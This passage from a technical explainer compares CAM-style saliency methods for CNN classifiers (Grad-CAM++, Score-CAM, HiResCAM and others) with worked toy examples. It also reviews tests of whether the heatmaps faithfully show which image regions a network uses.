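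Calling Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM⁺ equivalent still overstates their similarity. With class-score gradients, the logarithm of the ratio between the two methods' probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, so the probabilities often differed by a factor of about 1.5 on a single image. In the running example, the equivalence fails completely because $F_k g$ is 16 for one channel and 4 for the other. That network has no negative gradients, so Grad-CAM⁺ gives the same map as Grad-CAM, with the top-left cell twice as bright as the top-right, whereas Grad-CAM++ makes the top-right cell brighter.

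Networks with a pooled head show when to expect such differences. The gradient there is the head's weight divided by the number of positions, so $F_k g$ is the weight times the channel's mean, which is the channel's contribution to the class score. When hundreds of channels share the score, most contributions are small and the coefficients stay near 1/2, but they move away from 1/2 when a few channels dominate. In the toy train network, rails contribute 6 and windows contribute 1, and Grad-CAM++ shrinks the ratio of their weights from 3:1 to 1.125:1. Grad-CAM++ therefore loses the exactness that Grad-CAM has on such networks, and shows the windows at 30% of full brightness instead of the correct 11%.

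Lerma and Lucas also warn that the formula is numerically unstable because its denominator can come close to zero. Across the 10,000 images, they found coefficients as low as −1,398,101 and as high as 559,241. This instability matters less if the activations have passed through a rectifier, as they usually have. $F_k$ then can't be negative, so the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies the coefficient there by zero. The instability matters more in layers that allow negative activations.

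Lerma and Lucas found that some code called Grad-CAM already averages only the positive gradients, so it's worth checking which version a library uses. Cai objects both to rectifying the gradients and to rectifying each channel before the sum, because opposing evidence in a cell then no longer cancels out. The map may then highlight objects unrelated to the class. Cai's example is the map of "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, for a photograph of a cat and a dog. The orchid is the network's least likely class, so a good method should mark neither animal.

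Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM++ had better confidence and localization scores than Grad-CAM on most of their tests. They also showed 13 people with no background in the field pairs of heatmaps for 250 images and asked which one better described the object. With each image worth one point, Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. The researchers interpreted this as greater trust in the network, but the study has the same weakness as Grad-CAM's user studies, because the participants could not know which regions the network had used.

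The Grad-CAM++ paper also reports training a small network partly to match a larger network's heatmaps. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the small network's error was 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ maps, 6.86% with Grad-CAM maps and 6.78% with no maps. The largest gap is 12 images in a test set of 10,000, too few to show that either kind of map carries better information about the larger network.

### How Score-CAM uses masked images

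Score-CAM (2020) is designed to avoid noisy or vanishing gradients. It makes a large change to the image and measures the result, rather than calculating the effect of a tiny change in an activation.

It starts with an ordinary forward pass, which provides the feature maps. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and scales it to run from 0 to 1. This gives a mask $M_k$ for each channel, bright wherever the channel is active. Multiplying the image $I$ by the mask keeps those areas and darkens the rest. The network then processes the masked image, and Score-CAM records the score for the chosen class, $s_k = S_c(I \odot M_k)$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A softmax over the channels turns these scores into weights:

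$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

Score-CAM applies this softmax across the channels for a single class, not across classes as a classifier's final softmax does. It then sums the original feature maps, each multiplied by its weight. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) notes that the usual ReLU changes nothing if the activations have already been rectified, because all the weights are positive.

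For the running example, assume that masking a cell of the image also sets the features in that cell to zero. The mask from $A_1$ keeps the top-left and bottom-right cells, so the score is 8. The mask from $A_2$ keeps only the top-right cell, so the score is 4. Softmax turns 8 and 4 into weights of about 0.982 and 0.018, and the map is

$$0.982\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+0.018\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}3.93&0.07\\0&3.93\end{pmatrix}.$$

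The unused cell again ties for the highest value. The table compares the finished heatmaps with how much the score falls when each cell's activations are set to zero.

| Cell | Fall in score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top right | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Score-CAM measured the effect of $A_1$'s region correctly, because showing the network only the top-left and bottom-right cells does produce a score of 8. But this measurement doesn't show which of the two cells was responsible, and multiplying the whole feature map by one weight attributes the score to both.

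Ablation-CAM, which also uses no gradients, has the same problem. It sets one channel at a time to zero inside the network and uses the relative fall in the score as that channel's weight. Removing $A_1$ lowers the score from 12 to 4 and removing $A_2$ lowers it to 8, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The heatmap is identical to Grad-CAM's. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines gradient-based and score-based weights, but also gives each channel a single weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues identified this shared design as the fault and found that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all highlighted a part of the image that their test network could not use.

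Score-CAM can also highlight a cell because of a channel that has no effect on the network's output. If we add a third channel to the running example, with an activation of 4 in both left-hand cells and a weight of zero everywhere in the head, its mask keeps the top-left cell. The masked score is therefore 8, and the channel gets the same weight as $A_1$. The bottom-left cell, previously blank, now appears at half brightness. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM would both give the extra channel a weight of zero, but Score-CAM's weight measures how much the channel's region contributes to the score through all the channels active there.

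In a real network, darkening one area of an image also changes the features in neighboring cells. The masked images look unlike anything in the training data, and the edges of the mask may activate filters. Score-CAM avoids the uncertainty of gradients, but its weights depend on how the network handles such images, which is also uncertain.

### The cost of one pass per channel

Score-CAM needs one forward pass per channel on top of the initial one, which means 512 extra passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 for that of ResNet-50. Cai reports that Score-CAM took more than 32 hours on the 50,000 images that Grad-CAM processed in half an hour. At about 2.3 seconds per image, Score-CAM is fast enough for looking at a few heatmaps but can be too slow for studying a whole dataset.

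Eshghi and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. Cluster-CAM groups similar feature maps so that it needs fewer passes. gScoreCAM, designed for CLIP (a network that matches images with text), uses gradients to select the most important channels and runs the masked passes only for those. This makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM, but it relies on gradients, which Score-CAM was designed to avoid.

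### What the softmax and the baseline do

The softmax over channels strongly affects the heatmap. If the weights in the running example were proportional to the masked scores of 8 and 4, the finished heatmap would match Grad-CAM's, with the top-right cell at 0.5. Softmax instead gives the channel with the 4-point higher score about 55 times the weight, which dims that cell to about 0.02. Doubling the head's weights would raise the masked scores to 16 and 8 and dim the cell further, to about 0.0003, but would not change Grad-CAM's heatmap.

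Accounts of Score-CAM also differ on what goes into this softmax. Cai uses the class score, as do Taimeskhanov and colleagues, but *Poly-CAM* (2022) describes the masked result as the probability from the network's own softmax. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax over channels, no channel can have more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The map is then close to a plain average of the feature maps and depends little on the class. If the running example had a sigmoid output, the masked probabilities would be 0.9997 and 0.982, the weights would be about 0.504 and 0.496, and the top-right cell would appear at 98% of full brightness instead of 2%. When comparing Score-CAM heatmaps from different libraries, it helps to check which version each one uses.

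Score-CAM's definition also includes a baseline image, whose score it subtracts from each masked score. *Poly-CAM* lists uniform black, uniform gray and a blurred copy of the original as baselines that earlier work considered. The subtraction has no effect on standard Score-CAM, because softmax gives the same weights when every score changes by the same amount. The baseline matters only in variants that skip the softmax or use the baseline to fill in the hidden areas. In the standard version, multiplying by the mask sets the hidden pixels to zero. Zero is black if the mask is applied to raw pixels, but it is the average color of the training images if the code has already subtracted that average.

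*Poly-CAM* proposes also hiding the channel's region and measuring how far the output falls. In the running example, both measurements give class-score changes of 8 and 4 because the contributions are additive. The two measurements differ when the image contains redundant evidence, which hiding one region misses but showing that region alone can reveal.

Another weakness is that Score-CAM scales every mask to the range 0 to 1, so a barely active channel gets a mask as bright as a strongly active one. Eshghi and colleagues describe a later method, ScoreCAM++, which passes the feature maps through a steeper function such as tanh to separate strong activations from weak ones. Its confidence scores were much better than Score-CAM's, which suggests that scaling alone can change such scores a lot.

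### Channel weights as Shapley values

The rules for setting channel weights so far are largely heuristics. Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together, offer a more principled way. The calculation starts with every channel set to zero and restores the channels one at a time, recording how much the class score changes as each one returns. A channel's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. The values always add up to the total change in the score, and a channel that never affects the score gets zero.

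*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) treats the feature maps as players in a cooperative game and weights each one by its SHAP value, a form of Shapley value for explaining predictions. Computing exact values would require testing every combination of channels, which is impossible when there are hundreds. LIFT-CAM, the paper's method, approximates them in a single backward pass with DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value. Eshghi and colleagues caution that the results therefore depend on the choice of reference and only approximate the true SHAP values.

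The Shapley value is a good measure of how much a channel matters. Suppose either of two channels is enough to produce a score of 10. Ablation-CAM removes one channel at a time, which doesn't change the score, so it gives both a weight of zero. Starting with neither channel and adding just one would give each the full 10. The Shapley value averages each channel's contribution over both orders of adding them. This gives each channel 5, so the shares add up to the actual score.

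It doesn't show where in the image a channel matters. In the running example, the channels' Shapley values are exactly 8 and 4. Using them as weights produces Grad-CAM's finished heatmap again, with the unused cell at full brightness. XGrad-CAM, another variant, avoids inflating the total. It divides each channel's contribution (the sum of its gradients times its activations) by the channel's total activation before using it as a weight. This gives both channels a weight of 1 and produces the map

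$$\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

These values add up to 12, the correct score, but a third of that total sits in a cell that contributed nothing.

The shares also depend on which quantity is being divided. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that adding the same amount to every class's weight for one channel leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the heatmaps. In the toy train network, subtracting 4 from both classes' rails weights changes them from 3 and −1 to −1 and −5. The gap between the "train" and "bus" scores is still 7, so the probabilities are the same. But the "train" map now has negative values on the tracks, and after ReLU it highlights only the windows. Shapley values of the "train" score would change in the same way, but Shapley values of the difference between the two scores would stay the same.

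Cai's 2025 account handles positions by redefining each player as one position in the grid, together with the activations of all channels there. *Shap-CAM* (2022) had already treated positions as players and used their Shapley values directly as the heatmap. In the running example, these values are 8, 4, 0 and 0, the same as the fall in the score for each cell.

Cai derives a shortcut by assuming that the score changes in a straight line as positions are removed, at the rate given by the gradient. The rise in the score when a position returns is then the same in every order, so no averaging over orders is necessary. The Shapley value of position $(x,y)$ becomes

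$$\phi(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

This is HiResCAM's formula before ReLU. Grad-CAM gives the same result, up to scaling, when the mapped layer feeds directly into global average pooling. At other layers, Cai's theory doesn't show that Grad-CAM's values are Shapley values.

Cai also proposes ShapleyCAM, which adds second derivatives to account for curvature in the score. It needs one extra backward pass, which added about ten minutes to Grad-CAM's time on the ImageNet validation set. ShapleyCAM averages the corrected gradients over all positions before multiplying them by the feature maps. When the class score is the payout, the running example has no curvature, so ShapleyCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM and marks the unused cell just as strongly. The ShapleyCAM-H variant skips the averaging and leaves that cell blank.

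## HiResCAM and when its guarantee holds

HiResCAM leaves out the averaging step that lets Grad-CAM highlight a cell the network did not use. Draelos and Carin multiply each activation by the gradient at its own position and then add up the products over all channels:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}\, f_k(x,y).$$

ReLU, enlargement and scaling follow as in Grad-CAM, and the cost is the same. In the running example, the gradients are the head's weights, so the map is

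$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting a cell's activations to zero lowers the score by exactly that cell's value, and these values add up to the score of 12. Grad-CAM's map for the same image adds up to 5 before scaling.

### The proof for a linear head

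A linear head multiplies every activation by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a bias term $b_c$:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y) + b_c.$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $f_k(x,y)$ is therefore $w_k^c(x,y)$. Substituting this into HiResCAM's formula gives

$$H_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, f_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_{x,y} H_c(x,y) = S_c - b_c.$$

The class score is a sum of terms, and each value in the map is the total of the terms from one location. Setting a cell's activations to zero removes only that cell's terms, so the score falls by exactly the cell's value in the map. Zeroing a group of cells lowers the score by the sum of their values.

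Draelos and Carin compare this to ordinary regression. In $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the weights describe the model in general, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one prediction. A convolutional network with a linear head is a regression on the features its earlier layers extract, and HiResCAM displays the products of those features and their weights.

The guarantee depends on what lies between the mapped layer and the score.

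| Between the feature maps and the score | Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree | HiResCAM gives each cell's exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then a linear head | Yes | Yes |
| A linear head without pooling | Usually not | Yes |
| Global average pooling, then several fully connected layers | Yes | Not in general |
| Several fully connected layers without pooling, or further convolutional layers | Usually not | Not in general |

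### Where pooling makes the methods agree

With global average pooling and a linear head, a channel's gradient is its weight $w_k^c$ divided by $N$ at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both give the original class activation map divided by $N$. In the toy train network, both methods give 0.5 and 0.5 in the top half and 4.5 and 1.5 in the bottom half, which add up to the score of 7.

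The criticism of gradient averaging therefore does not apply to a standard ResNet or DenseNet mapped at its last layer, and switching to HiResCAM gains nothing there. This holds only if the mapped layer feeds directly into the pooling. A ResNet adds a skip connection to the output of its last convolution and applies a ReLU to the sum before pooling. Gradients taken at the convolution are zero wherever the ReLU outputs zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can produce different maps.

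Setpal and Liu (2026) state in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that Grad-CAM maps, unlike HiResCAM maps, do not add up to the class score. This is true of the running example but not of a standard ResNet-50, the main network in their experiments, because its pooling makes the two maps identical before ReLU.

Global average pooling makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree even when the rest of the head is not linear. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, turned malicious programs into images and trained a MobileNetV2 network to sort them into families. The network's head consists of global average pooling, a fully connected layer of 256 units with ReLU, and a final fully connected layer. The Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps differed by an average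 of $4\times10^{-8}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most $3\times10^{-7}$.

This happens because, after pooling, the score depends on a channel only through its mean, so a small change has the same effect at any position, whatever layers follow. Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute it to the small 7×7 feature maps, but size can't be the reason, since the methods disagree on the running example's 2×2 maps. The tiny differences they measured look like rounding error.

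Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can agree and still both be inexact. Suppose the toy train network had a hidden unit that subtracts 1 from the mean of the rails channel and applies ReLU, and that the score were 4 times the result. The mean is 2, so the score is 4. The gradient is 1 at every position in the rails channel, so both methods give the bottom-left cell 6 and the bottom-right cell 2. These add up to 8, twice the score. Setting the bottom-left cell to zero lowers the score by 4, although both maps give that cell 6.

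### Linear heads without pooling

Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM turns an inexact map into an exact one only when the network passes unpooled feature maps to a linear head, as in the running example. Such networks are uncommon. Draelos and Carin had to build their own for their experiments on photographs, because the two methods would have produced the same maps on the standard ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They took the convolutional layers of each network, added a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps, and connected its output directly to a fully connected layer. On these modified networks, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes they tested.

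One reason to avoid unpooled heads is their size. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid, so for 1,000 classes a pooled head needs about 2 million weights and an unpooled one about 100 million. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either the original class activation map on a pooled network or HiResCAM on any network that ends in a single fully connected layer. Anyone who can choose the architecture can therefore use an ordinary ResNet and get an exact map from the original method, without HiResCAM.

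### Several layers, and Gradient × Input

When several fully connected layers follow the feature maps, the gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes, and removing a cell is a large change. Cai's result that HiResCAM gives each cell's Shapley value assumes that the score changes linearly over the whole of that change, which is generally not true if the head contains rectifiers.

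Even a map that adds up to the score can be wrong about individual cells. Suppose the toy train network used the largest value in the rails channel instead of the mean, with a weight of 1. The channel's values are 0, 0, 6 and 2, so the score is 6. Only the bottom-left cell has a nonzero gradient, so HiResCAM gives it the full 6. Removing that cell lowers the score by only 4, because the bottom-right cell then has the largest value. The map leaves the bottom-right cell blank, although that cell would keep the score from falling to zero.

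Part of the guarantee holds no matter how many layers follow the feature maps. If the first of those layers has zero weights for a cell, the gradient there is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell blank. This is why it gave no heat to the blocked region in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test network, which has three fully connected layers. But a blank cell can still matter, as the bottom-right cell does here.

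The proof also fails at earlier layers, so maps from those layers, which have a finer grid, lose the guarantee as well as some ability to tell classes apart. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) proposes RefineCAM, which is meant to recover that ability by using the deeper layers to guide the maps from earlier ones.

Applying HiResCAM to the image itself, instead of to a layer's feature maps, turns it into an older method called Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the class score at that pixel. Draelos and Carin give three reasons why the choice of layer matters:

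- Gradients that have passed back through the whole network look like white noise, so Gradient × Input maps are too noisy to be specific to a class.
- Like Guided Grad-CAM, Gradient × Input kept giving convincing pictures for networks with random parameters. Draelos and Carin blame the multiplication by the raw image, which HiResCAM avoids.
- At the last convolutional layer of a network with a linear head, the gradients are simply the head's weights. A program can read them off during the forward pass, which makes it cheap to use the map in training.

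The argument about randomized parameters is plausible, but Draelos and Carin do not report a randomization test of HiResCAM. Feature maps also keep some of the image's layout, so multiplying by them could have a milder version of the same effect. The third reason holds only where the guarantee holds, and the first applies less the closer the mapped layer is to the image.

People also use HiResCAM on networks that the proof doesn't cover. *On Thin Ice* (2025) applies it to Faster R-CNN, an object detector, to explain how it finds animals in aerial images. It uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM because they keep more spatial detail, which matters for small animals. But the HiResCAM map comes from the last block of the detector's backbone, and further nonlinear layers separate that block from the class score, so the extra detail may be real but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

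In such cases, the argument for HiResCAM must rest on experiments. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) compared several methods on a network that classifies prostate cancer in microscope slides, and judged HiResCAM the best on a combination of quantitative measures and an expert's opinion. However, the expert, like the workers in Grad-CAM's user studies, could not know what the network had used. HiResCAM was much faster than occlusion, taking 2 hours rather than 3.3 days to produce maps for 87 slides.

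In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) used heatmaps from malware classifiers to mask the less important parts of the images, then trained other classifiers on what was left. HiResCAM's heatmaps worked better than Grad-CAM's. This suggests that HiResCAM found regions with more useful information, but a region can help a new classifier even if the original one didn't use it.

### From cells to pixels

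Even where the proof applies, it covers the cells of the last feature map, not the image pixels at the same locations. Each cell draws on a wider area of the image, called its receptive field, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a cell is not guaranteed to correspond neatly to the pixels at its location.

*FAME* (2026) found that this correspondence can break down in deeper networks. It used its own explanation method to trace individual cells of face recognition networks back to the image. In a 34-layer network, each cell drew on a fairly fixed local area. In the 50-layer and 101-layer versions, cells at the top of the grid also drew on the center of the face. A heatmap from one of the deeper networks could therefore highlight the forehead because of features around the nose.

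The network may also use areas that are blank in the heatmap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut the connections from the lower nine rows of a 14×14 grid, so the HiResCAM heatmap was blank over the bottom 61% of the image. But cells in the upper rows could still depend on pixels below them, and only the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the prediction. Over a third of the image could therefore affect the prediction but was always blank in the heatmap.

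Enlarging the map adds further errors. In the running example, it spreads some heat into the bottom half of the image, where both cells are zero. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each cell's value over the image in a bell-shaped pattern that approximates the cell's receptive field. This is more realistic than interpolating between neighboring cells, but it still assumes that each cell's influence is centered on that cell's position, an assumption that *FAME*'s results call into question. The proof strictly applies only to the unenlarged grid.

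### Negative evidence and the zero reference

ReLU removes part of what the proof guarantees. If the head's weight for $A_1$ at the bottom right were −2 instead of 0, the HiResCAM map would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&-8\end{pmatrix},$$

and the score would be 4. After ReLU, this map is identical to the one for the original network, whose score is 12. The bottom-right cell had as large an effect as any other, but the finished heatmap leaves it blank. With ReLU, the guarantee is that the heatmap marks every cell that raises the score, not every cell that the network used.

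A cell where positive and negative evidence cancel out is blank even before ReLU. Removing the whole cell would leave the score unchanged, but removing only one of the opposing features would change it.

How the score is divided also depends on treating zero activation as the reference point. Zero is a natural choice after a rectifier because it means a filter found no match. But it does not correspond to a blank patch of image, because the bias terms in the convolutional layers can still produce activations there.

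A different reference can change the ranking of the cells. Suppose the top-left activation in $A_1$ were usually 3 across the dataset, and the top-right activation in $A_2$ were usually 0. Measured against these typical values, the top-left cell contributes only (4 − 3) × 2 = 2 to the score, while the top-right cell still contributes 4. The top-left cell's other 6 points become part of a term that is the same for every image.

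Draelos and Carin leave the head's bias out of the map for a similar reason, arguing that a term that is the same for every image can't explain a particular one. By that reasoning, the part of an activation that is typical across images could be left out too. HiResCAM measures how much the score would fall if a cell's features were set to zero, which is different from measuring what sets the image apart from others.

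### Evidence that every class shares

A map can be exact for the class score and still mislead about the predicted probability. *Beyond Softmax* made this point about channel weights, and Setpal and Liu extend it to single cells: adding the same grid of numbers to every class's HiResCAM map leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the running example, raising every class's weight for $A_1$ at the bottom right by 5 adds 20 to every class score, and the map becomes

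$$\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right cell is now by far the brightest. HiResCAM correctly shows the cell's effect on the score, which would fall from 32 to 12 without that cell. But every other class would also lose 20 points, so the probabilities would stay the same. Whether the network "used" the cell depends on whether "used" means that the cell affected the score or the prediction.

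Setpal and Liu's remedy, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts one class's HiResCAM map from another's, which removes anything the two classes share. In the toy train network, the map for "train" minus the map for "bus" is −0.5 and −0.5 in the top half and 6 and 2 in the bottom half. These values add up to 7, the difference between the two scores. If these are the only two classes, that difference gives "train" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-7})$, or about 0.9991. Grad-CAM's probability map on a pooled network uses the same differences, but multiplies them by factors that make the map fade when the network is confident.

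With many classes there are many such differences, so Setpal and Liu also offer a single map that subtracts the average over all classes. This map loses some of the guarantee. If a cell adds 1 to the chosen class, 0 to a second class and 2 to a third, the average is 1 and the map for the chosen class shows zero, even though removing the cell would change the three classes' scores relative to one another. A cell can be ruled out as an influence on the probabilities only when the difference between the chosen class and every other class is zero.

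Setpal and Liu then used these maps to train networks to rely less on backgrounds. In one test, all the training photographs showed waterbirds by water and landbirds on land. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.7% of test images with the usual backgrounds but only 41.7% of those with swapped ones. Cells outside the bird accounted for 46% of the map's total absolute value. Penalizing the contrastive values in those cells during training cut their share to 13% and raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds to 73.3%.

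The smaller share proves little, because the training was designed to reduce it. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the maps track what the network relies on. It is weaker evidence that subtracting other classes' maps helps, since Setpal and Liu note that HiResCAM and ContrastiveCAM coincide in this two-class task. On ImageNet, where the subtraction matters, accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%.

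The retrained bird classifier was right 94.4% of the time on the usual backgrounds but still did much worse on swapped ones. One possible reason is that cells over the bird also take in some of the background, which a penalty on the other cells cannot prevent. When Setpal and Liu doubled the grid to 14×14, accuracy rose to 79.1% on swapped backgrounds and stayed at 94.4% on the usual ones. This is what we would expect if coarse cells were part of the problem.

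## Testing whether a heatmap marks regions the network did not use

When a network's head is not linear, there is usually no proof that a heatmap is faithful, so researchers have to test it. The simplest test is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes. A stricter test is to build a network that cannot use part of the image and see whether the heatmap leaves that part blank.

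### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. First, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the layer that outputs the class scores and working back to the first layer, and compared the map at each step with the original. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized them. Such a network gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images but can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

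Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps strikingly resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. They explained the resemblance using a network with a single random filter. In that network, the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby positions activate the filter, and that pattern changes at edges. A random network can therefore produce a recognizable outline of the object.

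Grad-CAM passed, as its maps changed when the layers were randomized and became more fragmented when the network was trained on shuffled labels. But the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they measured it with SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because large areas of a Grad-CAM map are smooth or blank, so two maps can match over most of the image even if their bright areas differ.

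Judging the change by eye is also unreliable. With Gradient × Input, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the map's rank correlation with the original, distinguishing positive from negative values, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the randomization check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Meeting it shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the map puts its heat in the right place. Suppose someone replaces the head's weights in the running example with these random ones:

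$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their averages are −0.5 and 1, so the Grad-CAM map becomes

$$-0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&4\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

After ReLU, only the top-right cell is bright. In the original heatmap, that cell was at half brightness, and the top-left and bottom-right cells were at full brightness. The map has changed substantially, so Grad-CAM passes the randomization test, but the original map marks a cell that the network did not use. Grad-CAM averages the gradients both before and after the randomization, so comparing the two maps can't show what the averaging does. A program that drew random patterns using the network's weights as the seed would also pass.

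### Maps that barely depend on the class or the image

A map can depend on the weights and still look nearly the same for every class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested for this in *CASE* by comparing the maps for each network's two highest-scoring classes on the same image. They measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed on a given network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images for each network and kept the ones it classified correctly. For DenseNet-201, they ran the test at two layers.

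| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalization layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Williamson and colleagues attribute the passes at DenseNet's last convolution to that layer's selective features. Fewer than 20 of its channels were active for the average class, compared with about 1,050 at the normalization layer. But DenseNet-201's last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so a map of that layer leaves out most of the evidence. Grad-CAM failed at the normalization layer, which includes all 1,920.

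A map can fail this test and still be faithful. ResNet-50 has a pooled head, so a Grad-CAM map taken just before the pooling shows exactly how much each cell adds to the class score. If the maps for two classes overlap there, both scores draw on the same cells. This is likely when the two highest-scoring classes are similar, such as two species of shark. The coarse grid adds to the overlap, because 5% of a 224×224 image is only about two and a half cells of a 7×7 grid. For a network with a pooled head, failing the test shows that the map can't explain why one class scored higher than the other. On VGG-19, which has no pooled head, the overlap could also come from gradient averaging.

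Passing the test can also be misleading. Williamson and colleagues note that Score-CAM's maps in their examples were often identical or absent, and a blank map may count as having little overlap with another.

Their own method, CASE, averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one. It then removes the part of the chosen class's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. CASE passed on every network and at both DenseNet layers, as expected, since it is designed to remove shared evidence. But hiding the brightest 5% of pixels lowered ResNet-50's confidence by similar amounts, 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM. This suggests that the regions Grad-CAM marked for both classes mattered to the network.

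Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found heatmaps that barely depended on the image. They trained a ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121 to sort semiconductor wafer maps into nine classes. The ResNet's Grad-CAM heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes. This was hard to see in the usual display because the wafer showed through the heatmap and made each picture look different. The DenseNet's heatmaps had a similar blob, usually in the lower left or lower right. Jia and colleagues confirmed that the gradients were not zero and came from the class score, which rules out two common coding mistakes.

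The networks had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of about 90%. When Jia and colleagues blanked out pixels in order of brightness on the Grad-CAM map, the predicted class's probability fell no faster than when they blanked out pixels at random. It fell much faster when they used the order given by RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how the probability changes. Both networks therefore relied on particular pixels, but the Grad-CAM maps did not identify them.

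The cause here may be the networks' design rather than gradient averaging. Both types of network normally have a pooled head and shrink an image 32-fold, which would reduce these 64×64 wafer maps to a 2×2 grid. Each of the four cells could then draw on the entire wafer. If Jia and colleagues kept this design, the upper-left cell may really have supplied most of the ResNet's score, but that would not show where on the wafer the evidence was. HiResCAM would have the same problem.

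A randomization check would probably miss such a blob, because its position seems to come from the network's weights. The blob is easier to spot by comparing the heatmaps of several very different images without the images underneath.

### A network with a dead zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested where heatmaps put heat by building a network with a dead zone, a part of the image that it cannot use. Any heat in the dead zone is an error, whatever the network has learned about the rest of the image.

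Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG-16, which has a stack of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. They removed the last pooling step, so the final feature maps kept a 14×14 grid. The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in every channel. They held its weights for the lowest nine rows at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

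Cells in those five rows also depend on pixels farther down, so the dead zone covers only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image.

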